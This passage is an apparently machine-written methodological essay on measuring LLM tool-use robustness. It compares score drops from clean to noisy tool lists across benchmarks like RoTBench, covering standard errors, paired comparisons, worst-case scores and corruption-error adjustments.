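| Interface | 100.0% | 95.8% | −3.1 | 4.2 |
| User request | 97.9% | 78.3% | 14.4 | 19.6 |
| Returned output | 75.0% | 31.9% | 60.8 | 43.1 |
| Runtime | 97.9% | 61.6% | 31.1 | 36.3 |

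Bad names and descriptions lowered the model's results by 4.2 points compared with the matching clean run. They appear to have improved results by 3.1 points when compared with the average, but that gain comes entirely from the 12 tasks the model failed in a different part of the experiment.

The four clean runs used the same tasks, so the difference between 36 and 48 must come from how each run presented them or from variation in the model's answers. Noise in returned output affects a second step, after the tool has run, and the team checked whether faulty formatting or length limits had caused failures there. A model that struggles with a test's format would lose points with or without noise.

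The matching baseline is the better choice, but even with it, the drop isn't a good basis for ranking. For noise in returned output, deepseek-v4-flash ranks sixth of the seven models when loss is measured from the average clean score. With the matching baseline it ranks first, with the smallest loss at 43.1 points, just ahead of claude-sonnet-4-6 at 43.2. Yet deepseek-v4-flash got 31.9% of these noisy cases right, the lowest score of the seven, while claude-sonnet-4-6 got 56.8%, the highest.

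The baseline in *AgentRobustBench* has a related fault, because the clean score covers tasks that the tests of duplicate names and misleading metadata leave out. RoTBench avoids this by using the same 105 requests at every level. But even there, a lucky Clean result would increase the drop at all four noisy levels.

### How large a gap chance can produce

GPT-4 chose the correct tool in 84 of 105 Clean cases and 61 of 105 Union cases, a drop of 23. RoTLLaMA went from 80 to 67, a drop of 13. The 9.52-point difference between their drops amounts to ten cases.

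The standard error is the typical size of a chance error in a result. If these four counts came from separate random samples, the standard error of the difference between the drops would be:

```
√[(0.800 × 0.200 + 0.581 × 0.419 + 0.762 × 0.238 + 0.638 × 0.362) / 105] = 0.088
```

The standard error is 8.8 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. The 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, would run from −8 to 27 points. On this calculation, the results don't rule out a slightly larger true drop for RoTLLaMA than for GPT-4.

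The range is even more sensitive to chance because it depends only on the highest and lowest scores, which tend to be the luckiest and unluckiest. Suppose a model chooses the correct tool 70% of the time in every environment, so noise has no effect on it. Its measured scores will still differ by chance, and the expected range grows with the number of environments. The table gives the approximate expected range when each environment uses a separate sample of requests.

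| Number of environments | Expected range with 105 cases in each | Expected range with 210 cases in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 10.4 points | 7.4 points |
| 10 | 13.8 points | 9.7 points |
| 20 | 16.7 points | 11.8 points |

A model unaffected by noise would typically still show a range of 7 to 10 points across RoTBench's five environments. The same model would look less robust on a benchmark with 20 levels than on one with five. The drop from Clean is less inflated because it depends on finding only the lowest score, not the highest as well, but with four noisy environments it would still average about 3 to 5 points for this model.

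Splitting the results by area also widens the range. GPT-4's range for tool selection averages 33.8 points across the seven areas, compared with 26.2 points for all areas combined. Noise may do more harm in some areas than others, but much of the increase would occur anyway because each area has so few cases.

### Using the same requests at every level

The calculations so far treat each environment as a new sample, but RoTBench uses the same 105 requests in every environment. A request that is hard in Clean is usually hard in Union too, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared difficulty. A model that answered each request the same way regardless of noise would have a range of zero.

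The students' scores suggest that the effect can be large. Judging by their scores, they answered about 35 questions in each environment. Five unrelated sets of that size would typically produce a range of about 12 points, but their tool selection scores had a range of 2.86 points, or one question. They probably saw the same questions each time and got mostly the same ones wrong.

The uncertainty for a model depends on how many of its answers changed in each direction. Both invented breakdowns below fit GPT-4's totals of 84 and 61.

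| Result for a request | All changes are losses | Losses and gains |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both Clean and Union | 61 | 49 |
| Right only in Clean | 23 | 35 |
| Right only in Union | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong in both | 21 | 9 |
| Drop from Clean | 21.9 points | 21.9 points |
| Standard error of the drop | 4.0 points | 6.2 points |

The standard error comes from the following formula, in which *b* is the number of requests right only in Clean, *c* is the number right only in Union, and *n* is the total number of requests:

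```
Drop           = (b − c) / n
Standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n
```

With 35 losses and 12 gains, the answers in the two environments are nearly unrelated, so the standard error is the same as for separate samples. With 23 losses and no gains, it is about a third smaller. A developer would also interpret the two breakdowns differently, because in the second, noise only makes some requests fail, while in the first it changes almost half of the results and the model sometimes succeeds only when the names are bad.

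The comparison between GPT-4 and RoTLLaMA also depends on how many of the same requests both models lost. Suppose that both models only lost correct answers and gained none. If all 13 requests that RoTLLaMA lost were among GPT-4's 23, the standard error of the 9.52-point difference would fall from 8.8 points to 2.9, and the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. If none of the 13 were among the 23, the standard error would be 5.6 points, and the difference could still be due to chance. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish these cases, but a list of each model's right and wrong answers would be.

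*AgentRobustBench* shows the benefit of comparing models on the same cases. It tested whether training on noise in the wording and the candidates helps with misleading metadata, and both models answered the same 696 cases. It estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the cases at random and compares both models on each draw. The improvement was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.8 points. Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples would widen the interval to about −0.1 to 8.4, so the improvement could no longer be distinguished from zero.

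*AgentRobustBench* doesn't seem to use this method for the drops in its main results. LoopTool-32B scored 77.9% with both the original and the rephrased parameter descriptions, a drop of zero, but the published margin of error is 8 points either way, about what separate samples would give. If few individual answers changed, the true uncertainty is much smaller.

However, reusing requests doesn't make a benchmark more representative. Even a very precise comparison of GPT-4 and RoTLLaMA on RoTBench's 105 requests might not hold for other requests. The 696 metadata cases include several versions of the same tasks, so the paired interval may be too narrow if the team resampled the cases individually.

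### When the worst case matters

A model's worst result is useful because an average can hide a severe failure at one noise level. One hypothetical model might choose the correct tool 70% of the time at all five levels, while another does so 85% of the time at four levels and 10% of the time when names are swapped. Both average 70%. A developer who uses tools from other people's servers cannot rule out swapped names, and an attacker could swap them deliberately. If a wrong call might delete files or send money, the 10% matters more than the average.

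A worst score also doesn't require an estimate of how common each fault is. No tool-use benchmark provides that estimate, but an average of all the levels implies one because it gives each level a weight.

These arguments support reporting the lowest score rather than its distance from a clean score. The lowest score would also have given Ye and colleagues a better argument for RoTLLaMA. Its lowest scores were higher than GPT-4's at every stage: 63.81% against 58.10% for tool selection, 39.05% against 32.86% for parameter identification, and 28.10% against 25.24% for content filling. However, none of these differences would be distinguishable from chance if the cases were independent.

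The lowest score is also biased downward, because the minimum of several measurements tends to be low partly by chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a noise level, such as lists with shuffled names, before the test, or by using some requests to find the worst level and different requests to measure it.

The gap is still useful for estimating how much bad names lower a particular model's score, and so how much a developer might gain by correcting them. It can also fairly compare two models whose clean scores are about equal, because the one with the smaller drop must then have the higher noisy score.

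The comparison between RoTLLaMA and the version trained only on clean examples nearly meets this condition. Their Clean scores for tool selection were 76.19% and 74.29%, but their drops were 12.38 and 34.29 points. The difference of 21.9 points has a standard error of about 9 even if the cases are treated as separate samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison is much better evidence for noisy training than the one with GPT-4.

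Even a small difference in clean scores can change the order of models that are close together. In the interface tests of *ToolRobustBench*, six of the seven models solved every clean task, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed two of 48. With heavy noise, Flash scored 80.6%, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.9%, but its score dropped by 15.3 points and Pro's by 18.1. If Flash had solved those two clean tasks, its drop would have been larger than Pro's.

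### Adjusting for the clean score

Researchers who test image classifiers faced the same problem earlier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with common kinds of damage. They measured performance on such damage instead of searching for the worst possible change to each picture. An early version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), defines two scores for each of 15 kinds of damage, using five levels of severity. Both compare a model with AlexNet, an older classifier:

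```
Corruption error          = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities
                            ÷ the same sum for AlexNet
Relative corruption error = sum of the model's increases in error from clean
                            ÷ the same sum for AlexNet
```

The benchmark averages each score over the 15 kinds of damage. Dividing by AlexNet's result prevents the kinds that are hard for every model from dominating the average. But within each kind, every model has the same divisor, so the relative score ranks models the same way the unadjusted drop does. A poor classifier with little accuracy to lose can still score well, so the relative score needs to be reported with the ordinary corruption error.

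The same calculation is possible for tool selection in RoTBench, with ToolLLaMA-2-7B-v2 as the reference model. RoTBench's levels could count as severities of one kind of damage or as four different kinds, so the table gives results for both methods. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Corruption error, levels as severities | Relative error, levels as severities | Relative error, levels as separate kinds |
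|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| RoTLLaMA | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| NexusRaven-13B-v1 | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

NexusRaven-13B-v1 has the best relative error under both methods, although it made more errors with noise than the reference model. The order of GPT-4 and RoTLLaMA depends on the method. GPT-4's improvement in Medium counts for more when each level gets its own ratio, because the reference model lost relatively little there. RoTBench's levels differ in both the kind and amount of noise, so neither method is clearly right. The plain corruption error, which doesn't use the clean score, gives the most sensible order for someone choosing among the three.

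Another adjustment, usually called effective robustness, compares a model's noisy score with the score that models of similar clean accuracy tend to get. In a straight-line fit to the scores of RoTBench's original six models, a model that scores ten points higher in Clean tends to score only about 6.5 points higher in Union, so stronger models tend to have larger drops.

For a model with RoTLLaMA's Clean score, the line predicts 53.8% in Union. RoTLLaMA scored 63.8%, ten points higher. NexusRaven-13B-v1 was only 2.7 points above its predicted score, and GPT-4 was 1.9 points above. RoTLLaMA and NexusRaven-13B-v1 have identical drops, but this measure separates them. However, a line through six models is very rough, and scores typically fall about four points above or below it. A benchmark would need results from many more models before it could use small differences from the predicted scores.

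No adjustment can make up for one model having trained on the test's types of noise when another has not. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* forbids training on any of the 75 combinations of corruption type and severity in its test. RoTLLaMA was trained on the same types of noise that RoTBench uses, while GPT-4, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, had no comparable training. If RoTLLaMA did much better than GPT-4, that would show that training on these types of noise helps, but not that RoTLLaMA would handle a new type better.

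### Results that would support a ranking

The most useful change would be to publish the number of correct answers for each level and each operator. RoTBench's Heavy score combines several operators, so two models can have the same score for different reasons. A developer worried about misleading tool names needs the result for shuffled tool names alone, alongside the clean result for the same requests. Cases where the noise missed the correct tool should have their own row, because they mostly measure something else.

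For every noisy condition, a benchmark could also report the four counts in the earlier breakdown: right both times, right only without noise, right only with noise, and wrong both times. These counts take up little space, and readers could use them to calculate the drop, its margin of error and the number of answers that changed. Comparing two models properly also requires the result for each request, since the margin of error depends on whether both models failed on the same requests.

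A benchmark that uses random noise should test each request with several shuffles, but RoTBench shuffles the names on each list only once. That shuffle might give a train-timetable tool the name "send_email", which few models would associate with trains, and give a hotel tool the name "find_trains", which many would choose by mistake. Another shuffle might give "find_trains" to the email tool or leave it on the train tool. With only one shuffle per request, a reader can't tell how much of a model's score depended on which names the tools happened to get.

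Ten shuffles of each list would take 1,050 calls per model for this operator, which is manageable for a test of single calls. The benchmark could then report how often the model succeeded on each request, and distinguish requests that fail under every shuffle from those that fail only when a particular false name is assigned to a particular tool. The margin of error should still be based on a sample of 105 requests, not 1,050 calls, because reshuffling the same lists provides no information about other requests.
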